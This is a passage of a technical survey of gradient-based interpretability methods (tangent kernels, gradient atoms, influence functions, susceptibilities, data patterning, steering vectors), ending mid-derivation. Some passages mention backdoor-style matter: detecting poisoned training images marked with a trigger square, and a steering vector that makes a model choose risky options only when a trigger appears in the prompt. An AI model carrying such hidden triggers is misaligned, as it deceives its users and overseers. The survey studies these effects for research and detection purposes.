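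Most successful networks are probably not lazy when they train from scratch. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime. Finetuning may be closer to the lazy regime. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that finetuning often followed the kernel theory if they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* interprets its stable kernels as a sign that finetuning mainly amplifies existing features. These results suggest that the initial kernel could help forecast finetuning, although such forecasts would miss any new features that finetuning did create.

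There is independent evidence that a trained network's kernel contains useful information about the network. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang et al., 2023) fitted simple models that predict a network's answers from the kernel similarity between a new input and each training example. The rank correlation between these models' outputs and the network's confidence ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. For BERT, an older language model, it was 0.81, compared with 0.52 when similarity was computed from the last layer's activations instead.

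Engel and colleagues also used the kernel to detect poisoned data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and gave those images a false label. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. When they measured similarity with the kernel, 99.99% of the flagged images had the square, compared with 1.65% when they used the last layer's activations. But similarity based on activations from several layers reached 99.71%, so gradients added little. Like Lin's experiments, this one studied a network that had finished training.

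### Gradient Atoms

Kernel eigenvectors are also limited by having to be orthogonal. K contains the inner products of gradients, so finding its eigenvectors is equivalent to PCA on the gradients. Researchers who study activations moved from PCA to sparse autoencoders because a network's features may overlap and outnumber its neurons, and the same move is possible with gradients.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, takes it for a finetuned language model. The model was Gemma-3 4B, which Rosser finetuned on 5,000 instructions and responses using a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million parameters. The method works as follows:

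1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document separately.
2. Correct for curvature with an approximation called EK-FAC, so that the parameters with the largest effects on the loss do not dominate. This step also compresses each gradient to 6,800 numbers.
3. Scale each gradient to length 1 and learn a dictionary of 500 directions, or atoms, so that every gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.
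4. Convert the atoms back into directions in the adapter's weights.

Rosser scores each atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Coherence exceeded 0.1 for 43 of the 500 atoms and 0.5 for only five. Those five correspond to short factual answers, grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting things into categories. The atoms generally group documents by type of task, not topic. Rosser says most of the rest are noise or overly broad mixtures.

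Unlike Lin, Rosser tested whether the directions affect behaviour, by adding or subtracting five of the atoms in the weights at various strengths. Each test used 100 questions and measured how often the model's answers showed the behaviour being tested.

| Atom | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Computer code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
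| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this direction controls them. The reductions are weaker evidence, because a change that damages the model can also stop it from doing something. Rosser notes that the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes/no atom. A comparison with random directions of the same size would have helped show whether damage caused the reductions. The bulleted-list atom barely passed the coherence threshold of 0.1, so an atom's coherence score was a poor guide to its effect.

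The gradients come from the model after finetuning, so they show how further training on each document would change it. Rosser describes the atoms as what finetuning taught the model, but a behaviour the model had learned perfectly would leave gradients close to zero.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use a gradient that does not vanish when a network fits its data. They run the network on two random inputs and measure the divergence between the outputs. They then take the gradient of this divergence with respect to the parameters, holding one output fixed. This gradient shows which changes to the weights would move the other output towards or away from the fixed one.

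Their method, L3D, learns a dictionary for these gradients. It converts each gradient into a list of coefficients, keeps the largest 10% across a batch, and uses only those to approximate the gradients. Each dictionary entry, called a subnetwork, is a low-rank direction in parameter space. Unlike the components in attribution-based parameter decomposition, the subnetworks do not have to add up to the network's weights.

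Chrisman and colleagues first used L3D on a network that compresses five features into two dimensions. L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. A harder network mixed ten inputs through five hidden units, so its mechanisms had to share weights. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients the researchers read from the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). In a deeper network that squared each of its five inputs, moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the matching output, even over fairly large distances.

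They also decomposed one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters into 100 subnetworks. One was most relevant where the model predicts "you" after "Thank", and another where it predicts "a" after "Once upon". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and both examples come from ten subnetworks that the researchers picked as favourites. They describe these results as mainly qualitative.

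### What the three methods recover

| | Kernel eigenanalysis | Gradient Atoms | L3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of | The network's outputs | The loss on each document | The divergence between two outputs |
| Result | A score for each input | A direction in the weights | A low-rank direction in the weights |
| Largest model tested | 270 million parameters | 4 billion parameters (adapter only) | One block of an 8-million-parameter model |
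| Test by changing the weights | None | Five behaviours | Toy networks |

The methods may be more similar than they look. Summing the inputs' gradients, weighted by a kernel eigenvector's entries, gives a direction in parameter space. Lin could therefore change the network's weights along this direction, as Rosser did with the atoms. Conversely, an atom's coefficients give every document a score.

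All three can find patterns that the network does not currently use. For example, an L3D dictionary for network B would probably include the direction of w2, which is currently zero. That direction is a false positive for someone who wants to know what B computes, but very important to someone about to finetune B.

An eigenvalue's size is also an unreliable guide to what a model is currently learning. *Spectral Reach* (2026) analysed the kernel of a language model with 3.8 million parameters and found a modest shift during training towards directions with smaller eigenvalues. A researcher who looks only at the top 25 eigenvectors could miss what a model learns late in training.

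### Have any of them forecast training?

None of the three papers uses its directions to predict the result of a training run. Chrisman and colleagues proposed finetuning a model only along chosen subnetworks, such as those involved in sycophancy, but did not try it. Rosser came close to making such a prediction. If an atom represents what a model would learn from certain documents, its sign should predict whether training on them makes the behaviour more or less common. But dictionary learning assigns signs arbitrarily, so Rosser tried both directions and reported the best result for each atom. A real test would determine each atom's sign from the documents, measure how strongly each atom contributes to a new dataset's gradients, and only then finetune the model.

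Other researchers have used the kernel to make predictions without interpreting its individual eigenvectors. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* uses the kernel's properties to predict how well different finetuning choices will perform, provided that a penalty keeps finetuning nearly linear.

For training outside the lazy regime, the closest thing to a forecast comes from Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. Grokking is a delay in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. Their theory starts from weight decay, which prevents the network from ever matching its targets exactly. If the kernel were fixed, the fraction of the target left as error along an eigenvector would be

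2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

for a network with one hidden layer, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 0.01, this is about 2% if Λ is 1 and 50% if Λ is 0.02. The leftover error then strengthens the kernel along patterns that matter for the task, until the network can handle new examples.

The theory predicts that the delay is proportional to 1 / (learning rate × weight decay), so doubling both should cut it to a quarter. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers on modular addition with different settings, and the delays followed this rule. However, they used the results to fit the boundary between networks that generalised and networks that did not, instead of calculating it from measured kernels. They also point out that linear models, whose features never change, can have delays that follow the same rule. The test therefore supports the theory's forecast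 of when a network will generalise, but provides little evidence about which features it will learn.

Kunin and colleagues predict which features a network learns, and in what order, for two-layer networks with very small initial weights. In their theory, all the neurons start inactive, and the next to become active is the one that most quickly builds a correlation with the remaining error. For modular addition with quadratic neurons, this means that the network learns the frequencies in the encoding of the numbers from strongest to weakest. They use gradients throughout, but they track individual neurons and don't need the kernel's eigenvectors.

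## Influence functions and susceptibilities: how a model responds to a change in its data

The tangent kernel gives the effect of a single training step, but developers often want to know about a whole training run, such as how the finished model would differ if one document had been missing from its data. Retraining without the document would show this, but repeating that for millions of documents would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and researchers later applied them to large neural networks.

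### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise L, the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ), where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z. The best parameters move slightly, and at the new minimum the gradient is again zero:

∇L(θ) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

As ε grows from zero, the first term changes at the rate H·(dθ/dε). Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term changes at the rate ∇ℓ(z). The two must cancel, so

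dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Let f be the query, meaning whatever we want to predict, such as the probability of a particular answer. It changes at the rate

−∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

which is the influence of z on f.

For example, a model could be a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each point z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so θ rises at a rate of 6 per unit of extra weight on that point. Each point has a weight of 1/4 in the average, so removing 10 means setting its extra weight ε to −1/4. The influence function therefore predicts that θ will fall by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Refitting the model without 10 gives θ = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

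The predicted fall of 1.5 is too small because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed. Removing one of four points also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing 1.5 by the remaining fraction, 0.75, gives the correct fall of 2. With a thousand data points, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

### The end of training instead of the first step

The influence function resembles the tangent kernel with an inverse Hessian in the middle, which changes what it measures. Take network B, which outputs s but has a large unused weight connected to t. Suppose B already fits the four inputs where s and t are each 1 or −1 and the correct output is s. We then add the example (1, 1) with a correct output of 2.

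| Test input | Change after one step with learning rate η | Change after full training with extra weight ε |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2η | ε |
| (0, 1) | 25η | ε |

The loss has curvature 2 along the pattern s and 25 along t, and the inverse Hessian divides by these numbers. Network B learns about t much faster, but the speed doesn't matter if training continues to the end.

Lin similarly argues that the kernel's top eigenvectors have no direct relation to the influence function, because the inverse Hessian suppresses the gradient directions that produce the largest eigenvalues. The kernel is probably a better guide than the influence function to a short finetuning run, but a worse guide to a long one.

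The size of B's unused weight doesn't affect the right-hand column either. If v2 were 1 instead of 5, the 25η would become η, but both influences would still be ε. Kim's objection that gradients depend on arbitrary units therefore doesn't apply to the exact influence function.

However, researchers rarely compute the exact version. Changing v2 alone has no effect on B's outputs, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. The table ignores such flat directions, but large networks have many of them. Researchers usually fix this by damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 1, the influences in the table become 0.67ε and 0.96ε, so damping restores some of the advantage of patterns that the network learns quickly.

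### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, too many to store. EK-FAC, the approximation Rosser used for Gradient Atoms, makes the problem manageable by ignoring interactions between layers and simplifying the curvature within each weight matrix.

On one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is δhᵀ, where h is the vector of incoming activations and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. EK-FAC treats h and δ as if they varied independently, so it needs only two tables, one recording how the entries of h vary together and the other doing the same for δ. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the two tables have about 34 million entries in total, compared with 280 trillion for the full curvature. Their eigenvectors give a set of directions in the weights. EK-FAC measures the average squared gradient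 along each of them, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For smaller models, the most influential documents often shared words with the query, while for the largest they more often shared its theme. The estimates were also surprisingly sensitive to word order, and reversing the order of a document's key phrases could reduce its influence to almost nothing.

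### Models that have not finished training

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the gradient of the average loss is zero, but developers usually stop training a language model long before that. In 2022, Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often disagreed with the results of retraining a neural network. Influence functions agreed much better with the solution obtained by starting from the current parameters, changing the weight of one example, and penalising both changes in the model's predictions on the data and large changes in its parameters.

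Suppose we stop training the mean early, at θ = 3. The formula predicts that removing 10 would lower θ by 1.75. Retraining without 10 would give 2, a fall of only 1, because retraining would also complete the unfinished run. If we instead remove 10 while penalising movement away from the current prediction of 3, as Bae and colleagues do, θ falls by 2.33. The formula gives three quarters of this, the same fraction of the right answer as before.

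An influence function for an unfinished model describes an edit to the current model better than it describes a new training run. This may be enough to trace a behaviour to the documents behind it, but someone who plans to filter the data and retrain needs a separate test.

### Different methods, different documents

Some ways to rank training documents take less computation than influence functions, such as comparing plain gradients, activations or words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 finetuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Methods that used the same kind of information tended to produce similar rankings, but agreement between methods that used different kinds was low. The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from text embeddings, which are lists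 of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a document's meaning.

Even among gradient methods, adding the inverse Hessian changed the rankings so much that the average correlation between the rankings with and without it was negligible. But Schoenegger and Roth could use the difference between two documents' plain gradient scores to predict which one an influence function would rank higher. They fitted this prediction separately for each query, and a fit could associate higher gradient scores with lower influence rankings. Together, these results suggest that the two methods rank documents in a similar order for some queries and in roughly the opposite order for others.

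The methods also differed in which texts they ranked as similar. Word matching often picked up repeated phrases from prompt templates. Plain gradients and final-layer activations sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two share no topic. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the top-ranked documents, so they could show how much the methods' rankings differ but not which is right.

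### From one model to a cloud of models

Flat directions are a problem for any method that inverts the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the inversion in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* by taking many parameter settings near the trained one and measuring how the losses on different examples rise and fall together. Their method matched the best classical approximations. It saves the most computation when a researcher has a few specific examples to study, because the classical methods need a lot of computation before they can analyze any examples.

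Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use the same idea to study the parts of a network. They start with a probability distribution over settings w near the trained setting w*:

p(w) is proportional to exp(−N·L(w) − ½γ·‖w − w*‖²)

Settings with low loss are likely, and settings far from w* are unlikely. The constants N and γ determine how much each condition matters. The researchers then choose an observable φ, which can be any number that depends on the parameters, and mix a small share h of other data, such as computer code, into the training data. If L′ is the loss on the new data, the loss on the mixture is (1 − h)·L + h·L′, and different settings become likely. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ responds, divided by N:

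χ = (1/N) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The angle brackets denote an average over the distribution, and the derivative is taken at h = 0. The covariance is positive if φ and L′ − L tend to be high in the same settings.

The covariance arises because the new data multiply the probability of each setting by exp(−N·h·(L′ − L)), up to a constant factor. Settings that do relatively well on the new data gain probability, so if φ is usually high in those settings, its average goes up. All the averages on the right are over the original distribution, so calculating them doesn't require retraining the model or inverting a Hessian.

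We can apply this to the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 by dropping the γ term and setting φ = θ. The distribution of θ then has mean 4 and variance 1/N. If the new data consist only of 10, L′ − L equals −6θ plus a constant, so χ is 6/N. The average of θ therefore rises by 6 for each unit of h, which matches the influence function's result. Removing 10 completely corresponds to h = −1/3, which gives a predicted mean of exactly 2. The prediction is correct this time because mixing keeps the total weight of the data constant.

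This agreement is expected, because Nχ is exactly the influence function with a damping of γ/N when the loss is quadratic and φ changes linearly with the parameters. A susceptibility can add information beyond the influence function only where the curvature changes from one parameter setting to another.

In practice, researchers sample the parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise to each step, and pulls the parameters back towards w*. Baker and colleagues say nobody understands well how SGLD's hyperparameters affect the results.

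### What susceptibilities reveal about a network

Baker's group tested the method on a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The observable for each head was the increase in the model's loss when only that head's weights varied. They computed each head's susceptibility to giving single tokens in context more weight in the data, then used PCA to look for the main patterns.

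The largest pattern distinguished the starts of words from their ends and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next largest pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads in the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other eleven. The same separation appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. Earlier ablation experiments had already identified these heads, so the result is a good check on the method but not a discovery of the circuit. The susceptibilities for individual tokens correlated very little with the effects of ablation, which suggests that the two measures contain different information.

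Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, did the same for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks that marked italics, while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. The paper's theory predicts such grouping, since tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should produce similar responses.

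About half of the clusters (259) matched a sparse autoencoder feature, which is encouraging because the two methods start from different objects. The comparison is rough because the autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling becomes harder in larger models, or that the responses become harder to tell apart because larger models have learned more patterns.

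Systems with known algorithms also provide some evidence. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, studied 38,019 finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. All followed the same rule on a set of test strings. Their susceptibilities still differed, and the machines that sent accepted and rejected strings through completely separate states formed a large cluster of their own.

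All these studies use responses to new data to investigate what a network computes, much as Lin uses the tangent kernel to look for learned features. Given how a susceptibility is defined, it could also be used more directly, by changing the data and checking whether the network responds as predicted.

### Patterning: choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. If χ is a matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of data, a small change dh in the data changes the average observables by

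dμ = χ·dh,

ignoring constant factors. Someone who wants a particular dμ can solve for dh. For example, suppose that extra weight on data A raises two observables by 2 and 1, while extra weight on data B raises both by 1. To raise the first observable by 1 and leave the second alone, we add one unit of A and remove one unit of B. With more kinds of data than observables, there are usually many solutions, and patterning picks the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

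Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They identified the tokens most closely associated with the circuit's pattern of susceptibilities and multiplied their weight in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained with a multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

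That result may be explainable without the theory. Many of the chosen tokens came from repeated sequences, and we would expect a model not to learn to continue repetitions if its loss excludes them.

A second experiment is harder to explain so simply. Small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested, but the training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the two kinds of parentheses. The excluded strings reveal which rule it learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

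Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient to influence this choice. The coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a solution, and it is low if the solution's parameters can change in many ways without raising the loss. When two solutions fit equally well, the distribution over parameter settings gives more probability to the one with the lower coefficient. They used susceptibilities to identify which training examples would raise the coefficient of each rule. They then generated more examples of each type, without using any of the excluded strings, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

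| Training data | Intended rule | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are nested except for two closing parentheses at the end | Counting | 0.004 |
| Extra strings with nearly equal counts, mostly in the wrong order | Nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, and the first made every network use the counting rule. The second was meant to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but it worked by lowering the coefficients of both rules, with a larger drop for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

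### Patterning a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a bias in reward models. These models score possible answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots, but they often prefer answers that are long or heavily formatted. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias with Easy comparisons, where the better answer is longer or more formatted, and Hard comparisons, where the better answer is plainer.

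The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected its losses on RM-Bench. They used these estimates to weight the pairs in a way that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrained the model from the start with these weights.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
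| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain on Hard nearly equaled the loss on Easy, so the new model relied less on style but was no better at judging answers overall. On chat questions, the gap between Easy and Hard almost disappeared, but on code neither score moved by more than 0.3 points.

The worst side effect was on safety questions that a model ought to answer, where accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had reduced the weight of these pairs, and restoring it to normal shrank the fall from 44 points to 13, without reducing the gain on Hard. This is an advantage of intervening through data, since each weight belongs to an example that someone can read.

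The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points in a larger one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Their effect depends heavily on the model, so they are more than a description of the data. Reusing them within a model family also saves money, since calculating them took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors.

The main result looks somewhat better than it is because neither benchmark is an independent test. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the target and the strength of the reweighting.

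### A sampled distribution is not a training run

Susceptibilities predict how a distribution over parameter settings would respond to new data, but an optimiser follows a single path. The two can respond differently, as in network A. Both of its weights for t are zero, so gradient descent can never make it respond to t. Suppose we mix in the example (0, 1) with a correct output of 1. Settings near A whose two weights for t have the same sign do better on this example. The susceptibility of the output at (0, 1) is the variance of v2·w2, which is positive, so it predicts that the output will rise. The influence function correctly predicts no change, because the gradients it uses are zero.

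Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so this is an extreme case, but Wang and Murfet accept the general point. Their argument assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the distribution favours, which they call a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. They reply that they trained all their networks in the ordinary way, and the changes in the data still had the predicted effects.

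Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ran another test of this kind in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer to generate grids of occupied and empty sites in which an occupied path always runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. It did learn faster when they retrained it with more of the sparse grids, and more slowly with more of the dense ones. A person might have guessed this, though, because a sparse grid has fewer spare occupied sites, so each one on the path matters more.

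These experiments mostly test whether a response goes in the right direction, not whether it has the right size. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the data changes by trial and error, and the changes were far outside the range where the linear theory should hold. They say the theory gives only a direction, and that its usefulness for such large changes is an empirical finding. A direction may be enough for choosing data, but it is not enough for predicting how much a planned finetuning run will change a model.

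SGLD may not sample the right weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets, at 154 points during its training. They examined the sampler but did not compute susceptibilities. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times a weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards w* was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss.

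Ji and colleagues then sampled smaller weight changes that preserved the predictions. When a typical change was 2.5% of a weight's usual size, a quadratic approximation reproduced the average loss to within 0.04%. They also found that the curvature of each part of the network and the effect of ablating it tended to change together during training, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for factors such as the overall loss. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each part's ablation effects with the median across all parts, so much of it reflected a trend shared by the whole model.

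The study covers only one model and one artificial task. If its results hold for susceptibilities in general, samples close to the trained model would add little to a damped influence function, since the loss there is almost quadratic. Samples from farther away could add more, but they would describe models that no longer make the same predictions as the trained model.

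## Translating between weight changes and activation changes

Influence functions and the tangent kernel use gradients to predict the effects of training, while the persona-vector method uses only activations. The two approaches are related because changing a network's weights also changes its activations.

### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies the incoming activations h by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b, called the bias. If training changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output changes by

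(W + ΔW)·h − W·h = ΔW·h.

For a single linear layer with output Wh + b, changing the weights by ΔW shifts the output by exactly ΔWh, however large ΔW is. This shift depends on the input h, so the same weight change affects different inputs differently. A steering vector adds the same shift for every input, as a change to the bias b would. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to put finetuning, LoRA and steering into one formula, in which finetuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b.

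For example, suppose ΔW has a single nonzero entry, 0.1, connecting the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate. The outputs for the inputs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) shift by (0, 0.1), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0). The best constant shift to use in place of ΔW is the average, (0, 0.1). It is correct for (1, 0), too small for (2, 0), and changes the output for (0, 1), which should stay the same.

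A gradient step on one token changes W by −ηδhᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. On another token with activations h′, the shift is therefore

−η(h·h′)·δ.

So one step acts like a steering vector along −δ, with a strength that depends on how similar the two tokens' activations are. If h·h′ were the same for every pair of tokens, finetuning this layer would amount to adding a constant vector.

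Finetuning sometimes comes close to adding a constant vector to a model's activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) put a LoRA adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors it added on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost all the vectors lay along a single line, though they could differ in length or point in opposite directions. A constant vector extracted from the adapter reproduced part of what the model had learned, but less reliably than the adapter did.

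A constant shift can still affect behaviour differently on different prompts. In the same study, a vector always added at the last token made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. The study's preliminary evidence suggests that later attention layers combined the vector with information from the trigger.

### Can steering replace finetuning?

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, published in March 2026, extend the comparison to a whole MLP layer. In the simplest case the layer computes W₂·φ(W₁·h), where φ is a nonlinear function. To first order, a shift Δh in the layer's input changes the output by

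W₂·φ′·W₁·Δh,

while small changes to the weights change it by

W₂·φ′·ΔW₁·h + ΔW₂·φ(W₁·h).

Here φ′ is a diagonal matrix of φ's slopes. The first terms have the same form, but a shift in the input produces no term that corresponds to ΔW₂. Adila and colleagues therefore shift the activations after the model adds the MLP layer's output back to the layer's input. A shift there can also make up for changes in attention.

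They trained a small adapter at this point in every layer, using the same data as for full finetuning. On six reasoning tasks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapters' average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full finetuning. Training the adapters updated only about 0.04% as many parameters as full finetuning did.

However, the shift these adapters add is a low-rank linear function of h, so they are not steering vectors in the usual sense. When Adila and colleagues trained a constant vector for each layer, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full finetuning. The largest gap was on a nested list operations task, where Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with constant vectors and 77.1% with finetuning. A rank-one adapter, which is barely larger than a constant vector but depends on the input, did better than the constant vectors on three of the four models.

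Constant vectors can do better on other tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and found that, in nearly all cases, constant vectors improved them about as much as full finetuning did. LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. These results fit the idea that this kind of training mostly strengthens abilities the model already has.

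Even a shift that depends linearly on the activations cannot copy some weight changes. Suppose a block outputs x + max(0, x), and finetuning doubles the second term. The output for x = −1 stays at −1, while the output for x = 1 rises from 2 to 3. A linear shift would multiply the block's output by a constant, and no constant produces both results. Adila and colleagues also warn that their equivalence is first-order and may fail for large changes.

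The results above mostly compare accuracy on the trained task. Two models can be equally accurate on mathematics even if only one has stopped refusing harmful requests. The experiments therefore support steering as a low-compute alternative to finetuning, but provide much less evidence about what finetuning does to a model.

### Turning a trained adapter into a steering vector

In *First-Order Steering* (October 2026), Kunda, Kurz and colleagues translate a finished LoRA adapter into a constant vector. They multiply the adapter by a strength s, so the weights become W + s·ΔW, and calculate how fast the activations change as s rises from zero. This rate depends on the prompt, so they average it over many prompts.

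The translation has two sources of error, and Kunda and colleagues derive a bound for each. The first is curvature, meaning that the activations may not change in proportion to s. The second is variation between prompts, which averaging removes. A single linear layer has no curvature, and its average shift is ΔW·h̄, where h̄ is the average of h over prompts. The error on a particular input is therefore ΔW·(h − h̄).

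They tested the method on adapters for three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The table shows how often the models' answers had a requested style, averaged over the three styles. Some tests requested several styles at once.

| Model | Adapters in all layers | Vectors in all layers | Vectors in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
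| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% |

In one layer, the translated vectors averaged 46.4% across the three models, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Comparing adapters with vectors in all layers is a fairer test of the translation, and there Mistral and Gemma lost about half of the effect or more. In these two models, analogies fell from 76.0% and 61.5% with the adapters to 0.3% with the vectors. Bullet points declined much less, possibly because they need roughly the same change on every prompt, while a good analogy depends on the topic.

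The method also needs a finished adapter. It can help to describe what finetuning did, but it can't forecast a run that hasn't happened.

### From activation shifts back to weights

The reverse translation is exact for one input at a time. To make a linear layer add a shift d when its input is h, we can change its weights by

ΔW = d·hᵀ / ‖h‖².

Multiplying the weight change dhᵀ/‖h‖² by h gives d. For another input h′, the shift is d·(h·h′)/‖h‖², which is zero if h and h′ are at right angles.

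Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) apply this to prompts in *Learning without training*. The earlier text in a prompt affects an MLP layer by changing its incoming activations. They prove that, in a simplified transformer block, deleting some of that text and making a rank-one change to the MLP's first weight matrix leaves the output exactly the same. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the architectures of the Llama and Gemma models. But the weight change differs for each token the model processes, and the derivation does not immediately give one update that works for every query. A prompt can therefore have the same effect as finetuning on one input, even if no single finetuned model reproduces its effect on all inputs.

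Further training can also change what a translated edit does. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into a model's weights and then finetuned the model. The steered behaviour could weaken considerably, but finetuning reversed only 0.09% of the weight edit on average and never more than 0.79%, even though the finetuning update was 2.9 times larger along the steering direction than along random directions. Checking only whether the edit was still in the weights would have missed the change in behaviour.

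### From influence functions to persona vectors

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects gradients to the score Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced with persona vectors. The derivation starts with an influence function and simplifies it until only activations remain.

Let a(x) be the activations at a chosen layer on a test prompt x, and let v be a persona vector. The number v·a(x) measures how strongly its trait is present. For a training example z with loss ℓ(z), let g(z) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that layer. Finally, let J(x) be the table of derivatives of a(x) with respect to every parameter. With the signs corrected, the derivation is as follows:

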